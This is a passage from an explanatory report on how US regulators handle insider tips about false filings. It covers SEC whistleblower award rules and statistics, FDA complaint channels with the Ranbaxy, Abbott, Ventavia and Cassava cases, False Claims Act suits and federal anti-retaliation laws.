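This last requirement depends on what the staff did with the tip as well as on whether it was true. The SEC denies claims when the information never reached the enforcement staff or they did not use it. If two accountants report the same rebate scheme a month apart, and the later one adds no new facts or documents, the SEC is likely to pay only the first, even though both are right. The NRC, by contrast, would record both concerns as substantiated.

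#### The people who know the filing best

Some of the people best placed to expose a false filing normally cannot claim an award for what they learn at work. The SEC's rules exclude compliance officers and internal auditors, as well as outside accountants who find the problem during a required audit. They also exclude directors and officers who hear about it from someone else or through the company's reporting system. Without these exclusions, an internal auditor who found a misstatement could make more money by taking it to the SEC than by getting the company to correct it.

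A compliance officer or internal auditor can claim an award under three exceptions: if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, if they reasonably believe that the company is about to obstruct an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they reported the problem to the right people inside the company. In June 2026 the SEC used the first exception for a chief compliance officer who had warned it about an ongoing investment scheme and supplied key nonpublic documents. It awarded the officer 30 percent, according to Outten & Golden, although it had not yet collected any money to pay the award.

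The SEC does not require other insiders to report to their company first, but the rules give them a reason to. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally. If the company investigates and reports itself to the SEC, she can receive credit for everything its investigation found. These rules protect her place in line, but a company that learns of a complaint early still has a chance to tidy up the evidence, as Exelon had at Peach Bottom.

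### From claim to final order

A panel of senior enforcement officials, the Claims Review Staff, examines the applications for each covered action and issues a *preliminary determination* that recommends either a denial or an award of a specific percentage. The claimant can ask to see the record the panel relied on and has 60 days to object. If a claimant does not object to a recommended denial, the denial becomes final without a vote by the commissioners, as happened to one claimant in a 2026 SEC order. In contested cases, the commissioners decide and issue a *final order*. A claimant who receives nothing can appeal to a federal court, but nobody can appeal the size of an award between 10 and 30 percent.

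The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), issued on July 8, shows how the agency set awards for two claimants in the same case. One had joined in the fraud after noticing signs that the company was a sham. The SEC still paid this person an award but reduced the percentage because they had taken part.

The other claimant had applied too early, about 120 days before the SEC posted the notice. The SEC replied that the form lacked a valid notice number. The claimant resubmitted what appears to have been the same form 50 days after the 90-day deadline. In response to the preliminary denial, the claimant explained that he or she had no lawyer, had been caring for a sick relative and had suffered a sudden bereavement. The SEC had excused late claims before, including one that was a day late and another that was 18 days late. It refused this time, partly because the claimant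 had not explained how these events prevented him or her from resending a finished form. It did not decide whether the original tip was any good.

About one in five of the SEC's preliminary decisions on award claims in fiscal 2025 favored the claimant. The panel issued 82 preliminary determinations that recommended awards and 114 that recommended denials. The SEC also issued 198 preliminary summary dispositions, a faster procedure for claims that fail on straightforward grounds. The share of good tips that go unpaid is harder to estimate, because some people apply for awards in cases they had nothing to do with. Besides lateness and failing the three requirements above, an obvious ground for denial is that the person never gave the information to the SEC, perhaps because they took it to a journalist or another agency.

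Outsiders cannot use published orders to check whether the SEC treats similar claimants alike. In the July order, the SEC blacked out the company, the defendants, the total sanctions and the percentages.

### How the SEC sets the amount

The 10 to 30 percent range applies to the covered action as a whole, so if several people qualify, their combined awards must fall within it. A whistleblower who qualifies in the covered action can also receive 10 to 30 percent of what another agency, such as the Justice Department, collects in a related case based on the same information.

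Since December 2020, an SEC rule has made 30 percent the starting assumption when the SEC does not expect the maximum award to exceed $5 million and the claimant's record has none of the faults described below. The SEC can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if a maximum award would be against the public interest. Three invented cases show the results for a single whistleblower with a clean record.

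| Sanctions ordered | Money collected | 10 to 30 percent of it | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | Presumably $3 million |
| $50 million | $20 million | $2 million to $6 million | The SEC chooses within the range |
| $50 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the SEC collects later |

The presumption of a 30 percent award ends when the SEC expects to collect about $16.7 million, since 30 percent of that is $5 million. Oddly, a larger collection can therefore lead to a smaller award. A whistleblower whose case brings in $16 million can presumably expect $4.8 million, but one whose case brings in $20 million would get $4 million if the SEC set the award at 20 percent. The rules do, however, forbid the SEC to lower a percentage on the ground that the award would be large.

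#### Ordered and collected

The difference between the first two columns matters because people who run frauds have often spent the money. In the July order, the claimant who had joined in the fraud received a little over $18,000 from the SEC's own case. If that was 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, the SEC had collected only about $60,000 to $180,000 of the more than $1 million in sanctions it had won. The claimant also received more than $150,000 from related cases that another agency had brought.

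Annual totals need the same care. The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, but its adjusted total was about $2.7 billion after it removed judgments from one long-running Ponzi scheme case and sums it treated as already satisfied in other proceedings. Collection is not a problem for a whistleblower who reports a large, solvent company such as Monsanto, since the company can pay at once.

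#### What moves the percentage

Above the cutoff, the SEC weighs several factors, and the significance of the information usually counts most, especially when whistleblowers share an award. In August 2024, the SEC awarded two people a total of about $98 million. About $82 million went to the one whose tip prompted the investigations and who continued to help. The other, who came forward later and contributed significantly to one aspect of the case, received about $16 million.

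The SEC can also raise the award percentage for extensive help, for reporting through the company's internal system, and for cases that matter especially to law enforcement. Such cases include a fraud that is still taking investors' money, or one that took place partly abroad, where SEC staff would struggle to gather evidence alone.

The SEC can lower a whistleblower's award percentage for taking part in the misconduct, interfering with an internal reporting system, or waiting too long to report. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference. People who took part can still receive awards, and they often know the most about how a company produced a false filing. An award does not protect them from prosecution, and any penalty they have to pay themselves does not count toward it.

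The rule about delay is meant to counter a flaw in the award formula, which can reward a whistleblower for letting a fraud grow. Suppose an accountant could report now, when the case would bring in $20 million, or wait two years until it would bring in $40 million. She would earn $6 million now at 30 percent, but $8 million later even if the SEC cut her to 20 percent for waiting. The reduction alone may not be enough to hurry her, and the fear that a colleague will report first is probably a stronger incentive. In one July 2026 case described by Outten & Golden, a whistleblower waited at least 27 months, including about a year after hiring a lawyer, and still received about $3.5 million.

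#### Where the money comes from

The SEC pays awards from a separate account, the Investor Protection Fund, so they do not reduce what defrauded investors get back. Money from penalties and other sanctions goes into the fund, but generally not while its balance is above $300 million. If the fund cannot cover an award, the law requires a deposit from the sanctions in the case that led to the award.

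The fund held about $362 million at the start of fiscal 2025 and about $319 million at the end. During the year, the SEC paid whistleblowers about $170 million from the fund and made $60 million in new awards. Payments can exceed new awards because the SEC may pay an award in a later year than it grants it. A shortage of money therefore does not explain why awards were so low that year.

### What the SEC has paid

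From the start of the program to the end of fiscal 2023, the SEC awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people. Recent totals have varied widely. The table combines annual figures collected in National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* with recipient counts from the SEC and Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. The averages are total awards divided by recipients. The SEC counts a person twice if they receive awards in two final orders.

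| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | Recipients | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | About $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards account for most of the variation. The record award of $279 million was nearly half of the 2023 total, and without it that year's average award falls to about $4.8 million. A shared award of $98 million made up almost two-fifths of the 2024 total.

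The SEC rejected all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. It was only the second time since 2016 that the SEC had made no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year. A government shutdown closed the agency for about six weeks of that quarter, which may have delayed some award orders. The SEC awarded more than $158 million over the next nine months.

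The SEC's average award rose in 2026, although Wang reported that August that it had fallen to a "historic low". According to Wang's article, the SEC had by then awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, or about $3.5 million each. The average is about $3.3 million if it includes two more people whose awards the SEC had not disclosed, as the article's comparison of years does. Even this lower figure is more than two and a half times the 2025 average. The full-year average was $2.4 million, still nearly double the 2025 figure.

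Wang has a better case about the typical award. Three people had received $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, nearly 90 percent of the total. Fourteen of the 25 received less than $500,000, so the median was below that amount. But the article gives no medians for earlier years, so these figures don't show whether the typical award has shrunk.

The Senate committee that worked on Dodd-Frank wanted awards large enough to offset the risk of "career suicide". For an insider weighing that risk, the median award is probably a better guide than the rare $50 million award. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that large awards are what persuade senior executives to come forward. Researchers have published several studies on whether large awards also deter misconduct.

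Smoak and other lawyers, many of whom earn their fees from whistleblowers' awards, have interpreted the 2026 rebound differently. Part of the increase may be due to timing. The panel recommended 82 awards in fiscal 2025 but the SEC made only 48, so some of that year's recommendations probably became awards in 2026.

Awards may well fall again in a few years. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but Newsfile's *SEC Press Digest* (2026) reports that the agency treated $235 million of this as already satisfied in another case, leaving $860 million. Even if the SEC collected all of that and owed whistleblowers 30 percent of it, awards would total about $258 million, not counting any in other agencies' cases. The actual total will be much lower because many cases do not involve a whistleblower.

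### What the tips contain

Two people sent the SEC some 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Excluding their tips, the SEC received roughly 10,000 in fiscal 2024 and 15,000 in fiscal 2025, an increase of about half. The published total, which includes their tips, rose by only an eighth.

Whistleblower lawyers told Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, that artificial intelligence is producing a surge of tips, some of which may become strong cases. The total number of tips fell slightly in fiscal 2026. But if the two heaviest senders submitted fewer tips that year, the number from everyone else could still have risen. The SEC would have to publish those two senders' share again to show whether that happened.

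Market manipulation and fraudulent securities offerings made up 55 percent of tips in fiscal 2025. Corporate disclosures and financials, which would probably include a tip like the Monsanto one, made up 11 percent, or about 3,000 tips. The SEC brings few cases of this type. About 31 of its 348 actions in fiscal 2026, or 9 percent, concerned companies' reports, audits and accounts, according to National Law Review. Public companies and their subsidiaries faced less than 7 percent of that year's 235 stand-alone actions, the lowest share since at least fiscal 2013, according to a count by the consulting firm Cornerstone Research cited by Legal 500.

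An accountant with evidence of a misstated annual report can claim an award only if the SEC brings a case, so this may matter more to her than the award totals. The SEC says misconduct in financial reporting is still a priority, and it has formed a Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit. Its largest award of fiscal 2026, more than $50 million in April, went to someone whose tip had prompted an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).

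## What happens to tips about data filed with the FDA?

Unlike the SEC, the FDA pays nothing for tips, and it has no single office that receives them. A nurse who knows that a drug trial included made-up patients has to write to a different part of the agency than an engineer who knows that a company hid failures of its heart pump, and the two offices will treat their reports differently.

### Where a tip goes

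The FDA divides its work by product and publishes separate phone numbers and email addresses for complaints about trials of drugs, of biologics such as vaccines and gene therapies, and of foods. Complaints about drug trials go to the Office of Scientific Investigations, a unit of the FDA's drug center. The office checks whether the trial data in drug applications are reliable and whether researchers protected their volunteers.

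The device center has its own form for what it calls allegations of regulatory misconduct. FDA's *Reporting Allegations of Regulatory Misconduct* includes among its examples a manufacturer that hides information from the agency or gives it falsified documents. The sender can stay anonymous. The center assigns the allegation a number and judges the risk to patients. It may then inspect the factory, question the company or wait to see whether similar reports arrive. Unlike the NRC, it doesn't send a closing letter, so a sender who wants to know the outcome has to request the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The center recommends waiting at least 180 days before asking. Lawyers who have used the channel complain in FDA Law Blog's *Helping FDA Help Itself* that they usually received an acknowledgment the same day and nothing of substance afterwards.

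The FDA's Office of Criminal Investigations employs federal agents who handle suspected crimes such as counterfeiting and deliberate fraud. The agency also takes complaints from the public about products already on sale, such as reports of a pill that smells wrong or a baby who fell ill after drinking formula. Complaint coordinators around the country record these, and a national coordinator forwards reports to the right district office. The national coordinator also monitors the email inbox for whistleblower complaints, which mattered a great deal in the Abbott case.

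Published counts of these tips are patchy. The Office of Scientific Investigations received more than 900 "referrals" in fiscal 2023, according to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Annual Report* (2024). That number includes both complaints and reports that the rules require, so it doesn't show how many came from insiders. In 2005 the same part of the agency was receiving about 150 unsolicited complaints a year about misconduct in clinical research, according to FDA (2005). The device center expected about 2,500 allegations a year in 2023, up from an earlier estimate of 1,600, and attributed the increase to better tracking. FDA's *Allegations of Regulatory Misconduct Voluntarily Submitted* budgets four full-time staff to handle them. The staff give each allegation a risk score to decide which ones deserve attention.

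### From a complaint to an inspection

Suppose a nurse emails the Office of Scientific Investigations to say that two patients in a trial's records never came to the clinic. Staff at headquarters evaluate the complaint and, if they think it warrants a visit, assign a for-cause inspection. They choose the site and can tell the inspectors what to look for. An inspector would then compare the company's filed data against the clinic's own papers, such as appointment books, laboratory slips and signed consent forms, because there tend to be few such papers for invented patients.

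If the inspectors find significant problems, they leave the clinic or factory a written list called a Form 483. The agency then classifies the inspection. The most serious class, "official action indicated", can lead to a warning letter or a ban on the researcher taking part in further trials. Reviewers can also exclude the site's data from the application.

The FDA's drug center conducted more than 100 for-cause inspections in response to about 900 referrals from fiscal 2023, or about one for every nine. Two years later it investigated more than 900 complaints about research violations and issued 21 adverse inspection reports, according to RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff. These figures don't measure how many complaints were true, since the FDA can close a complaint without visiting the clinic. A violation also doesn't always affect a study's results.

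The FDA would have to inspect some trial sites even if nobody complained. In fiscal 2023 the Office of Scientific Investigations counted 418 inspections and remote checks in support of drug applications, about four times the number of for-cause inspections. Staff choose these sites with the help of software that ranks them by risk. The software can flag a clinic with unusually good results, but it can't point to particular patients.

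### When the FDA stops trusting a company's data

One false record gives an inspector reason to doubt the rest. The FDA addresses this problem with its Application Integrity Policy, which it adopted in 1991 after a scandal among makers of generic drugs (cheaper copies of brand-name medicines). Some firms had put the brand-name drug in their own capsules and tested it against itself. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reported that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications and four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities.

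FDA reviewers normally assume that the data in an application are honest unless something suggests otherwise. The Application Integrity Policy reverses this assumption for a company that has tried to subvert the review, for example with untrue statements or bribes. FDA staff stop the scientific review of the affected applications while they investigate which of the company's submissions they can still rely on. To restart the review, the company has to cooperate with investigators, identify the people responsible and remove them from any say over the data, have outside experts search for further false data, and carry out a plan to prevent a recurrence. The agency can also move to withdraw drugs it has already approved, and it names the affected firms in its *Application Integrity Policy List*.

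A drug maker can lose more money from a freeze on its applications than from a fine, because a generic drug earns the most in the months before competitors arrive. But the FDA needs strong evidence before it can freeze a company's applications, and it can limit the freeze to those that rely on data from a single factory. Both points affected the outcome at Ranbaxy.

### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, based in India, was a major supplier of generic drugs to the United States. Instead of repeating the original developer's large trials, a generic manufacturer files evidence that its copy releases the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate (*bioequivalence*) and that the pills keep their strength until the expiry date (*stability*). To measure stability, technicians store samples at a set temperature and humidity and test them after, say, three, six and nine months.

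Dinesh Thakur joined Ranbaxy in 2003 to manage its research information. The next year, the World Health Organization found irregularities at a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, and Thakur's boss, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to find out how far the problem went. Thakur's staff compared the company's filings in each country with its own records. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in 2013 that the staff found fabricated data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors in October 2004 and left the company soon afterwards. Thakur resigned in April 2005, and that August he emailed FDA officials under a false name.

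| Date | Months after the first email | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | 6 | FDA inspectors visit Ranbaxy's plants in India |
| June 2006 | 10 | The FDA sends a warning letter about the plant at Paonta Sahib |
| February 2007 | 18 | Federal agents search the company's US headquarters in New Jersey |
| April 2007 | 20 | Thakur files a qui tam suit, which the court keeps secret |
| September 2008 | 37 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from two plants |
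| February 2009 | 42 | The FDA applies the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib |
| November 2011 | 75 | The FDA approves Ranbaxy's copy of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug |
| January 2012 | 77 | Ranbaxy agrees to a court-supervised cleanup |
| May 2013 | 93 | Its US subsidiary pleads guilty and the company settles |

The FDA at first responded reasonably quickly for an overseas case. Thakur gave the agency internal documents and explained how Ranbaxy's records worked, so inspectors knew where to look. The next stage was slower because FDA staff had to check the company's claims against raw records in factories abroad, and Ranbaxy fought over access to audits by its own consultants. In July 2008 the Justice Department asked a court to order the company to hand over the audits.

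The blocking order, called an import alert, allowed border staff to hold the listed drugs without testing each shipment. The FDA told patients to keep taking their Ranbaxy pills, since it had no evidence that the pills were harming anyone. It also exempted one antiviral drug because Ranbaxy was the drug's only supplier in the country.

#### Why approvals continued

FDA reviewers kept approving Ranbaxy's applications for three and a half years after Thakur's email, with no formal policy to stop them. In June 2006, the month of the first warning letter, the company won approval for a high-strength version of the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Even a detailed accusation with documents attached doesn't entitle the agency to refuse an application. The reviewers also had files that looked complete, and the people who knew about the investigation worked elsewhere in the FDA. The NRC tells its staff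 to evaluate an allegation before making any licensing decision it bears on, and the Ranbaxy case is a good argument for that rule.

The FDA approved Ranbaxy's copy of Lipitor after the agency had officially stopped trusting data from the company's Paonta Sahib plant. The policy covered only that plant, and Ranbaxy planned to make the drug in New Jersey. There was also pressure to approve it. Ranbaxy had been the first company to challenge Lipitor's patents, which gave it the right to sell a copy for 180 days before rivals could get approval for theirs. Until the FDA approved that copy, the price of one of the best-selling drugs in the world would stay high.

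#### The settlement and the award

In 2013 the US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for selling adulterated drugs and four for making false statements to the FDA. It admitted reporting false dates for stability tests on several antibiotics. Technicians had run some tests weeks or months after the dates in the filings, and others on the same day or a few days apart instead of months apart. The company had also kept samples in a refrigerator for unknown periods without telling the FDA, which could make a drug seem more stable than it was.

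A reviewer could not have seen any of this in the annual reports, because the results and dates they gave were plausible. The evidence was in the laboratory's records and refrigerator.

Ranbaxy paid $500 million, of which $150 million settled the criminal charges and $350 million settled the civil claims by the federal government and the states. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal share of the civil settlement. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

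The problem continued after the conviction. In January 2014 the FDA banned ingredients from another Ranbaxy factory, at Toansa. Its inspectors found that staff there had retested failed materials until they got an acceptable result, and had not reported the failures. By then outside experts were checking the company's data under the 2012 agreement.

### Abbott: a complaint in the archive

The FDA read Thakur's email about Ranbaxy, though proving that the company's filings were false took years. In contrast, FDA staff overlooked a complaint about Abbott Laboratories' baby formula factory in Sturgis, Michigan. The plant made about 40 percent of Abbott's US formula, and Abbott had about 40 percent of the national market, so the plant supplied roughly a sixth of the country's formula.

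This account of the complaint comes mainly from *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department. On February 16, 2021, a lawyer for a former Abbott employee sent a complaint to the Department of Labor, which handles retaliation claims from food workers under a law that doesn't cover drug makers' staff. The Department of Labor has to pass such complaints to the FDA, and it emailed this one to the FDA's whistleblower inbox three days later. The post of national complaint coordinator was vacant, and one of the people covering it archived the message by mistake. FDA staff found it more than 15 months later, in June 2022, when a journalist asked about it.

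In October 2021 the same lawyer tried again, sending the complaint by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner, and emailing it to some of them. In the complaint, which a member of Congress later published, the former employee accused the plant of falsifying records, releasing untested formula and hiding information from FDA inspectors in 2019. Abbott said it had dismissed the employee for serious breaches of its food safety rules. District staff acknowledged the email on October 21, but they had no procedure for telling their superiors about it. The paper copies never reached the senior officials, which the FDA blamed on staffing problems in its mailroom during the pandemic. The acting commissioner received the complaint on February 14, 2022.

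FDA inspectors began a routine inspection of the plant on September 20, 2021, seven months after the first complaint had reached the inbox, but they hadn't received the complaint. On the same day, the agency recorded a report of a baby who had fallen ill with *Cronobacter*, a rare but sometimes deadly bacterium, after drinking formula from Sturgis. The staff who handled the report didn't know about the inspection, and the inspectors heard of the illness only after they had finished. The complaint alleged that the company had hidden things from inspectors, so having it could have changed what the inspectors asked to see.

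The for-cause inspection began on January 31, 2022, 102 days after the October email arrived. Part of the delay came from a COVID-19 outbreak at the factory, and part from the schedules of the whistleblower and the lawyer, which held up an interview for about two weeks in December. The inspector general noted that the FDA could have started the inspection without waiting for the interview. Samples from the plant tested positive for *Cronobacter* within about two weeks, and on February 17 Abbott recalled the products and stopped production, which made a national shortage of formula much worse.

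The audit does not show that every claim in the complaint was right, or that acting on it earlier would have saved a child. The FDA found the bacteria in parts of the factory that don't touch the product, and genetic sequencing didn't match them to bacteria from any sick infant, although some of the infants' samples were no longer available for comparison.

The FDA agreed with the findings, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had begun to improve how it tracks paper mail, according to Fortune (2024). Eight of the inspector general's nine recommendations are now closed, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The closed ones include training more people to cover the whistleblower inbox and giving senior officials regular reports on open whistleblower complaints. The one still open concerns the FDA's power to order a formula recall.

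### Ventavia: one contractor in a large trial

In September 2020, Brook Jackson was a regional director at Ventavia, a small Texas company that ran three of the 153 sites in the main trial of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. After about two weeks in the job, she emailed the FDA a list of a dozen problems, and officials replied. She wrote that staff had left volunteers unobserved in a hallway after their injections, been slow to follow up side effects, stored vaccine at the wrong temperature and mislabeled laboratory samples. Ventavia dismissed her the day she sent the email. She later also accused the company of falsifying data and of letting staff learn which volunteers had received the vaccine.

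An FDA official thanked her within hours and told her the agency could not comment on any investigation that might follow. An inspector phoned her a few days later, and according to her account in the medical journal *BMJ*, she heard nothing more. The FDA inspected nine of the trial's sites before it fully approved the vaccine in August 2021, but none of Ventavia's. After the *BMJ* published the story that November, the agency said it had full confidence in the data behind the authorization and approval.

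The FDA's confidence in the overall result was probably justified. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 of the roughly 44,000 volunteers. The trial counted 162 cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group, and removing 2 percent of the participants could hardly have closed a gap that large. The agency's decision not to inspect Ventavia's three sites is harder to excuse. It could have checked whether Jackson was right and published an analysis without the sites' data, so that everyone else could see whether the result held. Because it didn't inspect the sites, the FDA has neither confirmed nor refuted her allegations about them.

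Jackson filed a qui tam suit in January 2021 against Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor, claiming that they had obtained federal money for the vaccine by fraud. A Texas judge dismissed it in March 2023, largely because the government had kept buying the vaccine despite knowing of her allegations. She amended the suit, and the Justice Department, which had earlier declined to take part, intervened to ask for its dismissal. It argued that the case conflicted with federal public health policy and would waste the agencies' time. The judge agreed in August 2024. Jackson appealed that September, as court records on PacerMonitor (2024) show. According to Bowden's *Whistleblower Protections and Government Intervention*, a blog post sympathetic to Jackson, her lawyers have since argued before the appeals court that the judge should not have let the government intervene.

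### Cassava: outsiders with money at stake

In August 2021 a lawyer filed a *citizen petition*, a formal public request to the FDA, on behalf of two scientists who had never worked at Cassava Sciences. Cassava was developing simufilam, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, with Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York. The scientists pointed to images in published papers that appeared altered and asked the FDA to halt the drug's trials. They had also taken a short position in Cassava's shares, a bet that the price would fall.

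A short seller has reason to exaggerate but also to look closely, and the scientists' financial interest is not evidence of whether an image was altered. The larger difficulty was that the petitioners could point to suspicious bands in a published picture but could not produce the original film or the laboratory notebook. An insider at the laboratory might have known where both were.

The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 on procedural grounds, replying that a citizen petition is not the right way to request an investigation or enforcement action. It said the denial was not a decision about the substance, so the petition led to no public finding about the data. In 2023 the university's inquiry committee severely criticized Wang for poor record keeping, but without his original data it could not determine whether he had fabricated anything.

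The SEC got further by looking instead at what Cassava had told investors about a clinical trial. It alleged that the company had claimed in 2020 that simufilam significantly improved patients' thinking, without disclosing that the full data showed no measurable improvement in one type of memory, according to Stocktwits' *Cassava Sciences Says DOJ Has Closed Probe Into Allegations*. It also accused Wang of manipulating trial results. In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, and Wang and two former executives agreed to pay much smaller sums, all without admitting or denying the claims. Under the SEC's award formula, anyone whose tip led to the case could receive up to $12 million of the company's penalty, but the FDA could not have paid that person an award.

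Prosecutors in Maryland had indicted Wang that June, accusing him of using manipulated images to win federal research grants. Lawyers told Retraction Watch's *‘Rare’ criminal charges for data manipulation in Cassava case* (2024) that such charges are unusual. Government watchdogs often find manipulated data in scientists' grant applications, but few of those scientists are charged with major fraud. The case ended in October 2025, after the court had picked a jury, according to Dykema (2025), the law firm that defended Wang and called the outcome a complete vindication. Prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the indictment permanently, saying only that dismissal was "in the interests of justice", as Jaeger reported for the trade publication Compliance Week. In February 2026 Cassava announced that the Justice Department had also closed its investigation of the company, according to Reuters'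 *Cassava Sciences says US DOJ has closed investigation into company* (2026).

Simufilam failed its large final trial in November 2024, and Cassava gave up on it as a treatment for Alzheimer's. The failure isn't evidence that the earlier data were false, since many Alzheimer's drugs with honest data have failed at that stage. But the ordinary requirement of a large controlled trial kept an ineffective drug off the market without any finding of fraud.

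### Getting paid through the courts

Thakur and Jackson both sued under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who cheats the federal government out of money pay up to three times the loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The person who brings a qui tam suit, called the *relator*, files in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over the case.

If the department takes over the case, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of what the government recovers. If it declines and the relator wins alone, the share is 25 to 30 percent. A court can cut the share to 10 percent or less if the suit rests mainly on information that was already public. It can also reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted of taking part in it gets nothing. The government collected more than $6.8 billion in judgments and settlements under the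 act in 2025, according to Mondaq's *False Claims Act 2025 Year in Review*, a law firm's survey.

The act covers only false claims on public money, so a relator who alleges false data has to show that the company deceived the FDA, that the FDA approved the drug or left it on the market because of the deception, and that a program such as Medicare paid for the drug as a result. Many of these suits fail at the second step.

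#### Would it have changed the decision?

A falsehood counts under the act only if it is *material*, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could do so. The Supreme Court made this requirement stricter in practice in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenager in Massachusetts had died after treatment at a mental health clinic whose staff lacked the required qualifications and supervision, and her parents sued over the clinic's bills to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The Court allowed suits of this kind but called the standard of materiality "demanding". It said that if the government pays a claim in full while it actually knows that the company broke a rule, this is "very strong evidence" that the rule is not material.

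Later that year a federal appeals court in Boston applied this reasoning to the FDA in *D'Agostino v. ev3*. Jeffrey D'Agostino, a former salesman, alleged that a device maker had misled the agency to win approval for Onyx, a liquid that surgeons use to block abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The court noted that the FDA had known of his allegations for years and had neither withdrawn its approval nor demanded changes. For that reason, the judges would not let a jury decide that the agency would have refused approval if it had known the truth. They worried that juries could otherwise undo FDA approvals long after doctors had come to rely on them.

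This argument has considerable merit. FDA scientists are better placed than jurors to judge whether a flaw in an application matters, and a company shouldn't owe triple damages for a mistake that the regulator considers trivial. But the argument assumes that the agency investigated and reached a conclusion. The FDA had Jackson's allegations about Ventavia and never inspected the sites. It had the first Abbott complaint for 15 months without reading it. An unread or uninvestigated allegation doesn't give the agency what the Supreme Court called "actual knowledge" of a violation. The FDA may also keep a product on sale for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the data, as it did with the antiviral that only Ranbaxy supplied.

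The appeals court in San Francisco took a view closer to this in *Campie v. Gilead* (2017). Jeff and Sherilyn Campie, who had worked on quality control at the drug maker Gilead, alleged that it had bought an ingredient for its HIV drugs from an unapproved factory in China and concealed this. According to their complaint, Gilead needed three good batches to get the factory approved, and when two of the three failed its internal tests, it replaced them with others without telling the FDA, much as the valve company had filed only the tests that went well. Gilead argued that the FDA had learned of the problem and left the drugs on the market. The judges warned against reading too much into continued approval, partly because Gilead had since stopped using the factory. An agency has less reason to withdraw a drug once the company has fixed the fault, but the earlier claims could still have been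 false.

The Campies won the right to continue their suit, but it never went to trial. The Justice Department told the Supreme Court that it would ask for the suit to be dismissed, mainly because both sides would demand documents and testimony from the FDA. A judge granted the request in 2019. The department later had Jackson's case dismissed in the same way. In 2023, the Supreme Court confirmed in a Medicare billing case that the department can step into a suit it had declined to join and have it dismissed.

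Thakur avoided most of these obstacles. He sued before *Escobar*, the FDA had blocked the drugs and frozen the applications, and Ranbaxy settled, so no court had to decide whether the false stability dates were material. An insider whose tip the FDA ignores is in a much weaker position, because the drug stays on the market and the company can use the agency's inaction as a defense if she sues. A decision not to inspect can therefore reduce what a court will let her claim.

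Qui tam suits may not survive in their present form. A federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf in this way, and an appeals court heard the case at the end of 2025. The law firm Steptoe expected that the question could reach the Supreme Court as early as late 2026. If the Court agreed with the Florida judge, an insider with evidence of false data at a drug company would probably have to rely on the company being publicly traded and the SEC taking an interest.

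## What protects insiders who report?

Dinesh Thakur received his share of the Ranbaxy settlement almost eight years after his first email to the FDA. Insiders who report their employers can lose their salaries within weeks, and most never receive an award. The law also forbids employers to punish workers for certain reports, but no single federal statute protects all private employees. Congress has written separate provisions, often after a scandal in one industry, and small differences between them can decide a case before anyone looks at the facts.

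### Five federal laws

The table compares the provisions that matter most for filings with the NRC, the SEC and the FDA. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) takes retaliation complaints under the nuclear, Sarbanes-Oxley and food-safety laws.

| Law | Workers it protects | Reports that count | Deadline | Where to complain | What the worker can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
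| Energy Reorganization Act, section 211 | Staff of nuclear licensees, license applicants and their contractors, and of the NRC and Energy Department | Nuclear safety violations, to the employer or in official proceedings; refusing to break the rules | 180 days | Labor Department, then federal court if it has not decided in a year | Job back, back pay, possible damages, legal costs |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Staff of public companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud or breaches of SEC rules, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | 180 days | Labor Department, then federal court if it has not decided in 180 days | Job back, back pay, special damages, legal costs |
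| Dodd-Frank Act, section 21F(h) | Anyone who has reported to the SEC | Securities violations | Six years from the retaliation or three from learning the facts, and never more than ten | Federal court | Job back, double back pay, legal costs |
| False Claims Act, section 3730(h) | Employees, contractors and agents | Steps toward a qui tam suit, or other efforts to stop false claims on public money | Three years | Federal court | Job back, double back pay, special damages, legal costs |
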